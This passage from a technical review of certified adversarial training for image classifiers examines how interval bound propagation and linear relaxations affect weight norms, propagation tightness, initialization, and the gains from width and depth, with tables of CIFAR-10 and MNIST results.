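| 1 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 0.13 |

When r exceeds m, the bound cannot yet certify the input, and the loss falls as c shrinks, reaching its minimum when the network ignores its input. When m exceeds r, the input is certified and the loss falls as c grows. For the same gap between r and m, uncertified inputs push the weights down more strongly than certified inputs push them up. At c = 1, the slope of the loss is 0.73 for uncertified inputs and −0.27 for certified ones.

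The best scale for a whole dataset depends on the share p of inputs that are certified. If every worst-case lead is either 1 or −1, the best scale is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.39 for p = 80% and 0.41 for p = 60%. When p is 50% or below, it is zero. With ten classes the threshold is less simple, because an input that fails against one rival class may be safe against the other eight, and those comparisons favour larger weights.

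The ordinary loss on clean images has no radius term, so every correctly classified image pushes the scale up. In the mixed loss of Gowal and colleagues, where α is the weight on the bound-based term, the best scale in the two-class case is positive whenever the average of m − αr is positive. When α reaches its final value of 1/2, the average radius r can be up to twice the average margin m before the best scale drops to zero. Increasing ε gradually also helps keep the scale above zero, because r starts below m for most inputs.

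### Why a small norm says little about capacity

Multiplying the output layer's weights and biases by a positive constant c changes the loss but not the network's decisions. It also leaves every certificate unchanged, because c(m − r) has the same sign as m − r. The tightness of the bounds is a ratio of two radii, so it stays the same too.

The norm of a hidden layer is even less informative. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs and all later bounds unchanged. Any hidden layer can therefore have a large or small norm without changing the function, its certificates or the loss.

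Biases complicate this argument, because they shift an interval without widening it. If training shrinks the weights but not the biases, the network can lose nonlinearity. For example, the neuron ReLU(x + 0.5) bends at x = −0.5, inside the input range [−1, 1]. If training reduces the weight to 0.4, the sum 0.4x + 0.5 ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. The neuron is then always on and computes a straight line, and rescaling later layers cannot restore the bend.

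Shrinking the weights before a batch normalization layer does not tighten the bounds after it. If a neuron's bounds have a radius of 2 and its standard deviation over the clean images is 4, the normalized radius is 0.5. Halving the neuron's weights halves both numbers, so the normalized radius stays at 0.5. To tighten such a layer, training must reduce the radius relative to the variation between images, or reduce the learned scale that follows the normalization. The output layer usually has no normalization after it, so training can still change the overall scale of the logits.

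Exact zeros are different, because no rescaling can bring a zero weight back. A linear classifier shows how they arise. Suppose one feature equals 0.3 for the first class and −0.3 for the second, another equals 0.05 and −0.05, and ε = 0.1. With non-negative weights w₁ and w₂, the worst-case lead is

0.3w₁ + 0.05w₂ − 0.1(w₁ + w₂) = 0.2w₁ − 0.05w₂.

Any weight on the second feature reduces the lead, so training removes it. The radius term acts as an ℓ1 penalty of strength ε. The bound is exact here, so the zero weight comes from the demand for robustness, since an attacker can reverse the sign of the second feature. In a deep network, IBP can overestimate the radius, and training can then remove features that a robust network could keep. A count of zero weights doesn't show whether the demand for robustness or an overestimated radius caused them.

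### Measurements under linear relaxations

The ℓ1 effect also appears in training with tighter bounds. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, trained networks on a linear relaxation, which replaces each unstable ReLU with linear constraints. For a network with one hidden layer, their robust loss penalizes

ε‖W₁D₁W₂‖₁,

where D₁ is a diagonal matrix containing 0 for neurons that are stably off, 1 for those stably on, and a slope in between for unstable ones. This expression multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so contributions of opposite sign can cancel, which IBP does not allow. The penalty still grows in proportion to ε. Wong and colleagues reported that many filters and weights became identically zero, even in networks with large representational capacity.

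Their results on CIFAR-10 fit this account. At ε = 2/255, a network with 2.5 million parameters had a certified accuracy of 53.41%, against 47.25% for one with 0.2 million. At 8/255 the larger network did worse, with 16.57% against 20.75%, and its standard accuracy was also lower. Extra parameters helped only at the smaller radius, where the penalty was mild, although the larger network may have been harder to train at 8/255.

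As a remedy, Wong and colleagues trained a sequence of networks, each on the examples that the earlier ones could not certify. At 2/255 this raised the certified accuracy of a residual network from 53.89% to 63.59%, while standard accuracy fell from 68.28% to 64.07%. The additional networks thus certified many examples that a single network had not, but the remedy both avoids the penalty and adds parameters, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the zero weights.

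In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a small four-layer network on MNIST while raising ε from 0 to 0.3 over 60 epochs, and plotted the ℓ∞ induced norm of its second convolutional layer. Under the method of Wong and colleagues, the norm did not grow, and it fell slightly after about ε = 0.2. The verified error, the share of images without a certificate, began to climb at about the same time. Under CROWN-IBP training, the norm kept growing and the verified error did not rise much by ε = 0.3.

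Zhang and colleagues conjectured that linear relaxations over-regularize the network, especially at large radii, and suggested that a lack of capacity might explain the rising error. The two-class loss suggests that failed certification could also shrink the weights. As ε grows, more inputs fail certification, and those inputs push the weights down. A falling norm would then be a result of failed certification, and the plot cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

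The plot does not include plain IBP. In most of the researchers' experiments, CROWN-IBP starts with linear bounds and shifts to the IBP bound as ε grows, so its rising norm suggests that IBP training need not shrink the weights. The measurements show shrinkage only under linear relaxations, and the norm was measured for only one layer of a small network. The scaling argument, however, applies to any bound whose radius exceeds the margin, including IBP.

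Zhang and colleagues proposed an explanation, based on optimization, for why the tighter bound produced the smaller weights. The IBP calculation is a simple ReLU network of the same depth as the original, so gradient descent can find weights that make the intervals tight while still classifying well. The linear relaxation corresponds to a more complicated network, and they argued that the optimizer tends to tighten its bounds just by reducing the weight norms. In the two-class loss, if training cannot bring r below m, reducing c is the remaining way to lower the loss. They did not test either step of this explanation separately. They also found that a small ℓ1 penalty improved CROWN-IBP on unseen images at small radii, so some shrinkage can be useful.

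### An initialization that keeps radii constant

Ordinary initialization schemes make the weights too large for interval bounds. A sum of n terms with random signs grows only like √n, because the terms partly cancel, so these schemes choose weights of size about 1/√n to keep the signal stable. The interval radii add without cancellation, so they grow by a factor of about √n in each layer.

Shi and colleagues calculated the growth precisely. For random weights distributed symmetrically around zero, a ReLU halves the expected width of an interval, since an interval [l, u] is as likely as its mirror image [−u, −l] and their widths after the ReLU add up to u − l. The expected width therefore grows from one layer to the next by the factor

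(n/2) · E|W|,

where n is the number of inputs to each neuron and E|W| is the average absolute weight. For Xavier initialization, a common default, this factor is √n/4. In a fully connected layer of their network with n = 32,768, it is 45.25.

Their alternative draws weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n. The average absolute weight is then 2/n, which makes the factor exactly 1. In the layer with 32,768 inputs, the weights start out about 45 times smaller on average than under Xavier initialization.

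Such small initial weights did not reliably help by themselves. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adding the initialization to a network with full batch normalization lowered standard accuracy by 0.8 points and certified accuracy by 0.6 points in the 160-epoch schedule. Shi and colleagues noted that the initialization reduces the variance of the outputs, which may hurt early in training, when ε is small and the loss is close to the ordinary loss.

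A second warmup penalty applies when the average interval width in a layer exceeds twice the input width. Adding it raised standard and certified accuracy by 1.5 and 0.9 points. With both warmup penalties, the initialization improved the same accuracies by 0.7 and 0.8 points. The width penalty needs batch normalization, because without it training can satisfy the penalty trivially by making the network's outputs small. The best results came from networks that started with very small weights, which is further evidence against treating a small norm as a loss of capacity.

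### Penalizing weights or penalizing widths

*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) compares weight penalties with a direct penalty on interval widths. Its networks approximate a mathematical function so that a solver can search for its minimum. The solver needs one binary variable for each unstable neuron, and wide intervals weaken the estimates it uses to rule out cases. The paper computes the intervals over the whole input domain, not a small box around each example.

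The width penalty is the average of u − l over all hidden neurons. Its gradient passes through the full radius recursion, so the penalty affects each weight according to how much that weight widens later intervals. The table shows results for networks with five hidden layers of 25 neurons. Test error is relative to training without a penalty and averaged over three functions. The other columns are for one of these functions, the two-dimensional Ackley function, which has many local minima.

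| Penalty | Penalty weight | Relative test error | Unstable neurons (of 125) | Solver time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.00 | 125.0 | > 1,800 |
| ℓ1 | 0.0001 | 32.86 | 123.3 | 1,304 |
| ℓ2 (squared weights) | 0.0001 | 12.09 | 118.5 | 1,721 |
| Interval width | 0.0001 | 0.78 | 99.3 | 470 |
| Interval width | 0.001 | 1.75 | 66.5 | 2.5 |
| Interval width | 0.01 | 11.04 | 21.7 | 0.02 |

Rows with the same penalty weight are not directly comparable, because the ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties sum over all parameters and the width penalty is an average. Comparing rows with similar test error is fairer. The ℓ2 penalty at 0.0001 and the width penalty at 0.01 multiply the test error by about 11 or 12, but the first leaves 118.5 neurons unstable and the second only 21.7. At its mildest setting, the width penalty lowers the test error, so narrower intervals do not reduce accuracy on these functions.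 The networks are tiny compared with image classifiers, and the functions are easy for them to fit.

Shrinking all parameters together also does not make neurons stable, because it moves both ends of an interval towards zero without changing their signs. This may explain why the mildest ℓ1 penalty reduced the number of unstable neurons from 125 to 105 on Himmelblau's function, another of the test functions, but a penalty 100 times stronger left it at 125.

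## Propagation tightness

Interval bounds can be loose even when every neuron is stable, as in the worked example. Mao and colleagues measure the error in the bounds with a ratio, the propagation tightness τ. They derive the conditions under which the error vanishes, and argue that these constrain the weights strongly enough to explain why certified networks are less accurate. The conditions do constrain the weights, but they limit the functions a network can compute only under further assumptions.

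### The ratio of two boxes

A deep linear network with weight matrices W₁, W₂, …, W_L and input radii r₀ has two output radii:

true radius = |W_L ··· W₂ W₁| r₀

IBP radius = |W_L| ··· |W₂| |W₁| r₀

The true radius is that of the smallest box that contains every possible output. The IBP box has the same centre, the output for the unaltered input. The radii differ only because IBP takes absolute values before summing terms rather than after, so terms of opposite sign can cancel in the true radius but not in the IBP radius. For each output, τ is the true radius divided by the IBP radius. It equals 1 when IBP is exact, and a τ of 0.01 means that the IBP box is 100 times as wide as necessary.

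In the worked example, W₁ has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and W₂ is the single row (1, −1). Their product W₂W₁ is (0, 2), so with ε = 0.5 the true radius is (0 + 2) × 0.5 = 1. The product of their entrywise absolute values, |W₂||W₁|, is (2, 2), so the IBP radius is (2 + 2) × 0.5 = 2 and τ = 0.5.

The value of τ has a simple interpretation in terms of paths. A path runs from one input through one neuron in each hidden layer to an output, and its weight is the product of the weights along it. For a given input and output, let the positive paths add up to P and the negative ones to −N. The true effect of the input has size |P − N|, but IBP counts P + N, so it overcounts by twice the smaller of the two. Adding this up over all inputs gives

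τ = 1 − 2m,

where m is the share of the total absolute path weight that lies on the smaller side of each pair. In the example, x₁ reaches y by paths of weight 1 and −1, and x₂ by two paths of weight 1. One unit of weight out of four is on a smaller side, so m = 1/4 and τ = 0.5. When τ = 0.98, only 1% of the path weight is on the smaller side. When τ is close to zero, almost half of it is, and each output is a small difference between two large sums.

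Mao and colleagues prove that a continuous classifier picks the right class throughout a box exactly when every wrong logit minus the true one has a negative maximum there. IBP can therefore certify every robust input if it computes these differences exactly. When τ is low, IBP can still certify an input, but it needs a larger margin. At τ = 0.5, the margin must be more than twice the true radius.

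Shi and colleagues use "tightness" to mean the width of the IBP box. Their initialization controls that width by rescaling the weights, which leaves τ unchanged. The IBP loss doesn't measure τ either. Mao and colleagues found that networks trained at a very small radius have a low IBP loss at that radius because the IBP box is tiny, even though it is still many times larger than the true output box.

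### Local tightness in ReLU networks

In a ReLU network, τ depends on the input and on ε, and computing the smallest output box is intractable. Mao and colleagues therefore compare how fast the two radii grow as ε rises from zero. In a small enough box no neuron changes state, so the network is linear there and the earlier formulas apply to the active neurons alone:

local τ = |D_L W_L ··· D₁ W₁| **1** / (D_L |W_L| ··· D₁ |W₁| **1**)

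Here D_k is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each active neuron in layer k and 0 for each inactive one, and **1** is a vector of ones. The last layer has no ReLU, so D_L is the identity matrix. The division is separate for each output.

Once the box is large enough to make some neurons unstable, local tightness is only an approximation, and it can be a poor one for a single input. Lowering both hidden biases of the worked example by 0.9 leaves each sum at 0.1 on the clean input, so both neurons are on and the local τ is still 0.5. Over the whole box with ε = 0.5, both neurons are unstable. IBP returns [−1.1, 1.1] and the true range is [−1, 1], so the actual τ is about 0.91.

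Mao and colleagues expected such errors to be small on average, since typically only about 1% of neurons are unstable. To check, they computed τ exactly for a small three-layer convolutional network using mixed-integer linear programming, which represents each ReLU's state as a yes-or-no variable and is too slow for large networks. For MNIST networks they trained at ε = 0.05 with PGD or IBP, the average relative error stayed below 0.5% for radii up to 0.05 and reached 2.2% at 0.1.

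On CIFAR-10, with networks trained at ε = 0.005, the error remained below 0.3% for the PGD network, while the local formula overestimated the tightness of the IBP network by about 1.2%. The paper describes 0.01 as a large radius that exceeds 8/255, but 0.01 is about 2.5/255, and 8/255 is about 0.031. The exact check therefore supports local tightness much better at 2/255 than at 8/255, the two usual radii for CIFAR-10.

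Switching neurons off can increase tightness by removing paths whose contributions cancel. If the second hidden neuron of the worked example is off, the output is x₁ + x₂, each input reaches it by a single path, and τ = 1. If every neuron is off, both radii are zero and τ is undefined.

### When interval bounds are exact

A network is *propagation invariant* if IBP gives the smallest possible output box for every input box. Mao and colleagues prove that a two-layer linear network has this property if and only if, for each input and each output, no two paths between them have weights of opposite sign. The worked example fails this test because the two paths from x₁ have weights of opposite sign.

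Networks without negative weights always meet the condition, but ruling out negative weights greatly reduces what a network can express, and it is unnecessary. If the two hidden neurons compute x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁ − 3x₂ and the output adds them, all paths from x₁ are positive and all paths from x₂ are negative, so IBP is exact. Extra layers make the condition stricter because they multiply the number of paths. With 100 neurons per hidden layer, an input-output pair has 100 paths through one hidden layer and 10,000 through two.

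If all the weights are nonzero, exactness also restricts the signs of the end-to-end matrix W₂W₁. All paths from input j to output i have the same sign, so for any hidden neuron k, the sign of entry (i, j) is the product of the signs of the weights from j to k and from k to i. For any two inputs and two outputs, the product of the signs of the four corresponding entries is positive, because the sign of each of the four weights connecting k to these inputs and outputs appears in it twice. Every such block of four entries has an even number of minus signs, so any three of its signs determine the fourth.

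Applying this rule repeatedly shows that the first row and the first column determine all the other signs. In a d × d matrix, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are free, which is 19 out of 100 when d = 10.

For a classifier, the condition must hold for the differences between logits, since they determine the certificate. Suppose a two-layer linear classifier has nonzero weights throughout, the classes have distinct weights at each hidden neuron, and IBP is exact for every logit difference. The weights leaving any one hidden neuron then rank the classes. For each pixel, the end-to-end class weights must follow this ranking or its reverse, depending on the sign of the weight from the pixel to the neuron. For example, if brightening one pixel favoured cats over dogs over ships, brightening another could not favour dogs over cats over ships. This would be a severe limit on an image classifier, and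 it supports Mao and colleagues' description of exactness as strong regularization.

### The same function with different weights

The limit depends on the assumption that the weights are nonzero. The function with outputs x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ has a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The matrix contains a single minus sign, so the function violates the sign rule. But two layers can represent it exactly if W₁ is the identity matrix and W₂ is the function's own matrix. Each input then reaches each output by only one path of nonzero weight, so nothing can cancel and τ = 1 for both outputs. This does not contradict the theorem, because the identity matrix contains zeros.

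The same function also has a dense form. If W₁ has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), and W₂ has the rows (1/3, 1/3) and (−1, 1), their product is again the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). For the first output, τ is still 1. For the second, the absolute path weights sum to 6 and the absolute entries of the product sum to 2, so τ = 1/3. IBP is therefore exact for the earlier network but overestimates the range of the dense network's second output threefold, even though both networks compute the same function.

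This trick works for any linear function if the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input or the output, because one layer can compute the function while the other copies its input. For linear functions, exactness therefore restricts the weights of a sufficiently wide network but not the functions it can compute. The restriction on the weights can still restrict the function if the hidden layer is narrow or training never produces zeros in the right places.

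The sign rule still applies when a few weights are zero. Mao and colleagues assume that the relevant weights are nonzero at every hidden neuron, but the argument about signs needs only one hidden neuron that connects both inputs to both outputs. If such a neuron exists, the bounds cannot be exact for a block with an odd number of minus signs. Convolutional layers contain many zeros when written as matrices, since each neuron receives input from only a small patch. But their neurons usually connect neighbouring pixels to several outputs, so the rule still applies locally.

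The linear theorem doesn't establish how much a ReLU network must lose to obtain tight bounds. A nonlinear function generally needs useful weights on both sides of its ReLUs, so a ReLU network can't always copy the input through one layer. But the sign condition applies only to the neurons that are active for a given image, and different images can activate different neurons. A network with a high τ may have aligned signs, sparse weights or inactive neurons, and each may affect accuracy differently.

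### Why training on the bound raises τ

The worked example shows how training can tighten the bounds at the expense of the function. Replace the output weight of −1 with −b, where b lies between 0 and 1. While both neurons are on, the output is (1 − b)x₁ + (1 + b)x₂. With ε = 0.5, the radii are:

| b | Output | True radius | IBP radius | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x₂ | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ | 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
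| 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Lowering b reduces the IBP radius without changing the true radius, so training on the bound pushes the network to change its function without making the output less sensitive. The original network ignores x₁, but the tightest network in the table depends on it, which can make the classifier worse if x₁ is irrelevant to the class.

The bounds can also be made exact without changing the function. ReLU(2x₂ + 1) − 1 equals 2x₂ throughout this box, and IBP gives its true range of [−1, 1]. It needs only one hidden neuron, with a weight of zero on x₁. Gradient descent may or may not find such a form, and τ alone does not distinguish it from a network that no longer computes the original function.

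Mao and colleagues prove a general result about the direction of training in deep linear networks. Write W* for the absolute value of the end-to-end matrix and W† for the product of the absolute matrices. Let R(ε) be the average IBP loss at radius ε, so that R(0) is the ordinary loss. The theorem has two main assumptions:

- The tightness is the same for every pair of input and output, so W* = τW† with a single number τ.
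- For each entry, the relative gradient of W* with respect to the parameters is at most c times that of W†, where c is a constant below 1. The relative gradient is the length of the gradient divided by the entry, so the IBP radius must be proportionally more sensitive to the weights than the true radius.

The conclusion is

⟨∇(R(ε) − R(0)), ∇τ⟩ ≤ 0 for every ε > 0.

The left side is the inner product of two gradients with respect to all the parameters. Gradient descent moves against the gradient of the loss, so the part of each small step that comes from replacing the ordinary loss with the IBP loss does not lower τ. The part that comes from the ordinary loss may still lower τ, so the theorem does not guarantee that τ rises over a whole training run.

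The simplest form of the theorem sets c = 1/2. Its short proof, however, treats the slope of the loss as fixed while the weights change. The fuller proof accounts for this change and needs more assumptions. The inputs must lie between −1 and 1, and if no row of W* adds up to more than M, then c must satisfy

2Mc(1 + c) ≤ 1 − c.

With c = 1/2, this allows M to be at most 1/3, so no logit can exceed 1/3 in absolute value. With M = 10, c can be at most about 0.046, so the relative gradient of the true radius would have to be less than a twentieth of that of the IBP radius. For the November 2026 revision, Mao and colleagues formalized the paper's results and proofs in Lean. It is still unclear how closely real networks meet the assumptions. Even the worked example violates the first one, because the tightness is 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. The theorem therefore describes a mechanism for ideal networks,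 and evidence about ReLU networks has to come from experiments.

### Tightness by training method

Mao and colleagues trained a three-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at radii from 0.00001 to 0.05, using PGD, IBP and SABR. SABR finds an adversarial point with PGD and applies IBP only to a small box around it. With both IBP and SABR, tightness rose with the radius until it reached 0.98, which agrees with the direction the theorem predicts. PGD training barely changed tightness. The increase under SABR depended mainly on the size of its small box, not on the full perturbation radius.

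The tight networks had much lower standard accuracy, which also left them with lower certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005. From 0.01 upward, the gain in provability outweighed the loss in accuracy, and the IBP-based methods certified more images. Certified accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy, but at larger radii a more accurate network is of little use for certification if the verifier cannot analyse it.

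A second comparison used a four-layer convolutional network and added two methods, COLT and IBP-R. COLT runs attacks inside convex relaxations of the hidden layers and does not use interval bounds. IBP-R is mostly adversarial training, with a very small weight on an IBP penalty. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications, and the table has no certified accuracy for PGD.

| CIFAR-10 radius | Method | Tightness τ | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
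|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD | 0.001 | 81.2 | – |
| 2/255 | COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 | 60.7 |
| 2/255 | IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 |
| 2/255 | SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 |
| 2/255 | IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 |
| 8/255 | PGD | 0.007 | 69.3 | – |
| 8/255 | COLT | 0.057 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| 8/255 | IBP-R | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| 8/255 | SABR | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

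In the formula τ = 1 − 2m, m is the share of path weight on the smaller side, positive or negative. This share is about 49.95% in the PGD network at 2/255, where positive and negative paths balance almost equally, and only about 1% in the IBP network at 8/255. IBP training has removed nearly all the cancellation between active paths, and the sign conditions for exact bounds nearly hold around a typical image.

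At both radii, the methods' order by standard accuracy is the reverse of their order by tightness. Mao and colleagues take this as evidence that the regularization needed for tight bounds reduces accuracy. The sizes of the differences only partly support that reading. At 2/255, standard accuracy is 18.2 points lower with IBP training than with PGD. Most of that loss, 12.6 points, occurs between SABR and IBP, where tightness also increases greatly, with τ rising from 0.182 to 0.803.

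The pattern is different at 8/255, where COLT loses 17.6 of the 27.1 points that separate PGD from IBP, although its τ is only 0.057. Something other than near-exact interval bounds must account for much of that loss, perhaps the general difficulty of making a network provable at this radius. SABR and IBP have almost the same tightness but differ by 6 points of standard accuracy. The methods also differ in their losses and training schedules, so ranking the five methods cannot isolate the effect of τ.

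Certified accuracy does not consistently follow tightness. At 2/255, IBP-R and COLT certify the most images with the help of a stronger verifier, even though IBP alone would overestimate their output ranges roughly 30-fold and 110-fold. At 8/255, the two tightest networks have the highest certified accuracy, but the 0.2-point difference between them is too small to rank them. Mao and colleagues conclude that high tightness is neither sufficient nor necessary for high certified accuracy. Their later measurements in CTBench support this, with τ close to zero in the best networks at small radii. Some tightening may still help, since COLT and IBP-R both produce networks at least eight times tighter than PGD training does.

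The accuracies in this table are low by later standards, partly because the network is small. On the larger CNN7, Mao and colleagues obtained standard accuracies of 77.86% at 2/255 and 52.71% at 8/255 with SABR. IBP trails by about 10 and 4 points respectively, and these gaps are smaller than on the four-layer network.

Tuning also affects the ranking. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) searched for the best combinations of standard and certified accuracy on CNN7, whereas earlier studies had usually reported one setting per method. At 2/255, only SABR and MTL-IBP produced networks on the combined frontier, so the less tightly regularized methods kept their advantage. At 8/255, the methods differed much less in standard accuracy than earlier comparisons had suggested, and IBP and CROWN-IBP had the strongest guarantees among the more accurate networks.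 The six-point difference between SABR and IBP at nearly equal tightness may therefore be partly due to the settings used for each method.

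## Width and depth

Extra width slightly offsets any effective capacity a network loses by training on bounds, while extra depth soon stops helping. Mao and colleagues attributed this difference to propagation tightness (τ), the true output radius divided by the IBP radius. In an untrained network, τ falls much faster with depth than with width.

### Tightness before training

In a linear network with one hidden layer of n neurons, each input reaches each output by n paths, and the weight of a path is the product of the two weights along it. If the network's weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each path's weight is the product of two independent random numbers from that distribution.

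The average size of a standard normal variable is √(2/π), so each path adds 2/π to the IBP radius on average, and n paths add 2n/π. In the true radius the random signs partly cancel. If the second-layer weights are fixed, the sum over paths is normally distributed, and its variance is the sum of their squares, which is close to n when n is large. Its average size is therefore about √(2n/π). Dividing the two results gives

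τ ≈ √(π/(2n)).

The exact formula gives a ratio of average radii of 0.79 for two hidden neurons, 0.125 for 100 and 0.056 for 500, which is roughly the width of CNN7's last hidden layer. At that width the IBP box is about 18 times as wide as it needs to be.

The ratio is the same for any scale of the weights, including the very small scale that Shi and colleagues use. Mao and colleagues found that, with Shi and colleagues' initialization, the IBP loss of an untrained network stayed almost constant as width grew and fell slightly as depth grew, while τ dropped steeply with both.

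In a ReLU network, each neuron is off for a given input with probability one half, so about n/2 paths remain. This raises τ by a factor that approaches √2 ≈ 1.414 in wide networks. Simulations on MNIST gave 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one.

Depth has a much stronger effect. For a linear network with L layers whose narrowest hidden layer has n neurons,

τ ≤ τ(n)^⌊L/2⌋,

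where τ(n) is the two-layer value and ⌊L/2⌋ is the number of pairs of layers. The proof groups the layers into pairs, and each pair contributes a factor of at most τ(n). With seven layers of at least 500 neurons, τ is at most 0.056³ ≈ 0.00018, so the average IBP radius is more than 5,000 times the true one. Making a two-layer network four times as wide only halves τ. Measurements on untrained CNN7-style networks, with and without ReLUs, showed the same pattern of polynomial decline with width and exponential decline with depth.

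Training can raise τ, so these results apply only at initialization. They suggest that training has far more cancellation to remove in a deeper network.

### Bottlenecks

Untrained wide networks have looser bounds than narrow ones, but a narrow layer causes a different problem. Suppose that every image in a dataset has four pixels satisfying x₁ + x₄ = x₂ + x₃. Three numbers then describe each image completely, and a linear network with three hidden neurons can reproduce it exactly. One way is to compute half of each of the sums x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄, x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ and x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄, and to combine these with output weights of ±1/2. Points pass through without loss, but boxes do not:

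| Hidden layer | IBP radius of the four outputs | Smallest possible radius for the same function |
|---|---|---|
| 3 neurons, sums and differences | 3ε each | 1.5ε each |
| 3 neurons, copies of x₁, x₂ and x₃ | ε, ε, ε and 3ε | ε, ε, ε and 3ε |
| 4 neurons, sums and differences | 4ε each | ε each |
| 4 neurons, copies of all pixels | ε each | ε each |

Any linear network that reproduces the images through three neurons enlarges the box to an average radius of at least 1.5ε, because the input box contains images that break the rule x₁ + x₄ = x₂ + x₃. A fourth neuron is not needed to reproduce the images, but it allows the hidden layer to copy every pixel, which leaves the box unchanged.

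Mao and colleagues prove a general version. Their data have d coordinates but lie in a randomly oriented k-dimensional subspace. The network encodes each point along k perpendicular directions in that subspace and reconstructs it exactly. On average, IBP multiplies the input radius by ck, where c = 1/d + 2(d − 1)/(πd), which approaches 2/π ≈ 0.64 as d grows. For large d, the smallest possible box grows only like √(2k/π). With k = 100, the IBP radius is about 64 times the input radius and the smallest possible radius is about 8 times. The ratio of the two is the same function of k as the tightness of an untrained network of width k, because random signs cancel in the same way.

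When k = d, the network can use an identity matrix, which copies each coordinate through its own neuron and keeps every radius at ε. The extra width allows this solution but does not guarantee tight bounds. In the third row of the table, a full-width layer with other weights has the loosest bounds of all. The theorem also covers only one way of encoding the data, and the second row shows that IBP can be exact even through a bottleneck.

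Mao and colleagues study reconstruction as a stand-in for accuracy, citing evidence that image datasets have few intrinsic dimensions. But a classifier doesn't need to reproduce its input, and at some point it must discard most of the information in an image. The theorem gives a reason to expect width to help, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how much accuracy a network loses when a layer is narrow.

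### Fitting the training set

Mao and colleagues used IBP to train convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. They measured the share of training images that IBP could certify, which shows how well a network fits its training objective, separately from any overfitting. This share rose with depth up to seven layers and then fell.

The decline is a loss of effective capacity in the strict sense, because training failed to find deeper networks as good as the shallower ones even though the deeper networks had enough representational and certifiable capacity. If the added layers are as wide as their inputs, a 13-layer network can compute everything that a seven-layer network can, with the same interval bounds. An added layer with identity weights and no biases copies its inputs, because the outputs of the previous ReLUs are never negative, and IBP is exact for such a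 layer.

Tightness fell quickly as depth increased to seven layers, then rose. Mao and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign of stronger regularization, because deep networks start out so loose that training has to constrain them more. This explanation fits the curves, but the experiment does not distinguish it from the possibility that deep networks are harder to optimize under IBP for other reasons, with the higher τ as a by-product.

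As Mao and colleagues widened CNN7 from half to 16 times its usual width, tightness gradually fell, but the networks fitted the IBP loss better. The certified share of the training set rose steadily, with diminishing returns.

### Gains on test images

The gains on unseen images are small. The table shows the results Mao and colleagues obtained on CIFAR-10 for CNN7 at standard and double width, using a branch-and-bound verifier.

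| Radius | Method | Standard accuracy, 1× → 2× (%) | Certified accuracy, 1× → 2× (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.93 → 68.06 | 55.85 → 56.18 |
| 2/255 | SABR | 79.24 → 79.89 | 62.84 → 63.28 |
| 2/255 | IBP-R | 78.43 → 80.46 | 60.87 → 62.03 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 47.35 → 47.83 | 34.17 → 33.98 |
| 8/255 | SABR | 50.78 → 51.56 | 34.12 → 34.95 |

Greater width raised certified accuracy in 10 of the 11 cases Mao and colleagues tested, which included MNIST and TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). They write that width improved certified accuracy in every setting, but certified accuracy fell slightly for IBP at 8/255. The consistent direction is better evidence than any single gain, because most of the gains are below half a point. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points over three random seeds for the same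 configuration.

Mao and colleagues point out that the improvements are similar in size to several years of progress in certified training methods. They are still tiny compared with the gap in standard accuracy between IBP and adversarial training. Doubling the width recovers 0.13 points of the 21-point gap at 2/255, and about half a point of the 30-point gap at 8/255.

At 2/255, standard accuracy rose by 0.13 points for IBP, 0.65 for SABR and 2.03 for IBP-R, so the methods with lower tightness gained more. One would expect this if a loss that relies less on interval bounds lets training use more of the added neurons.

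Later runs at standard width weaken part of this evidence. De Palma retrained SABR four times on the standard CNN7 and obtained an average certified accuracy of 63.54%, slightly above the 63.28% that Mao and colleagues reported for the double-width network. For SABR, the gain from width is therefore no larger than the difference between two implementations. For IBP-R, De Palma's averages were 79.55% standard and 60.84% certified accuracy, and the double-width network is still 0.9 and 1.2 points better, respectively.

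The usual wide CNN7 has twice as many filters in every convolution, but its fully connected hidden layer still has 512 neurons, fewer than the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Its results therefore provide little evidence about what removing this bottleneck would do.

Fully connected networks, which are much smaller, gained far more from added width. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Mao and colleagues widened a network with six hidden layers from 100 to 200 and then 400 neurons per layer. With IBP training, standard accuracy rose from 85.70% to 88.42% and then 90.31%, and certified accuracy rose from 67.71% to 73.77% and then 79.89%. Tightness fell from 0.871 to 0.803. CNN7 certifies about 98% of the test images at this radius, so the small networks had plenty of room to improve. Width appears to help a lot when a network is too small for its task, and CNN7 does not seem too small for CIFAR-10.

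### Architecture comparisons from 2026

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* also tuned each method separately for five architectures on CIFAR-10 at 2/255: a five-layer CNN5, a nine-layer CNN9, and CNN7 at half, standard and double width. For each method, the researchers then collected the networks that no other network beat on both standard and certified accuracy.

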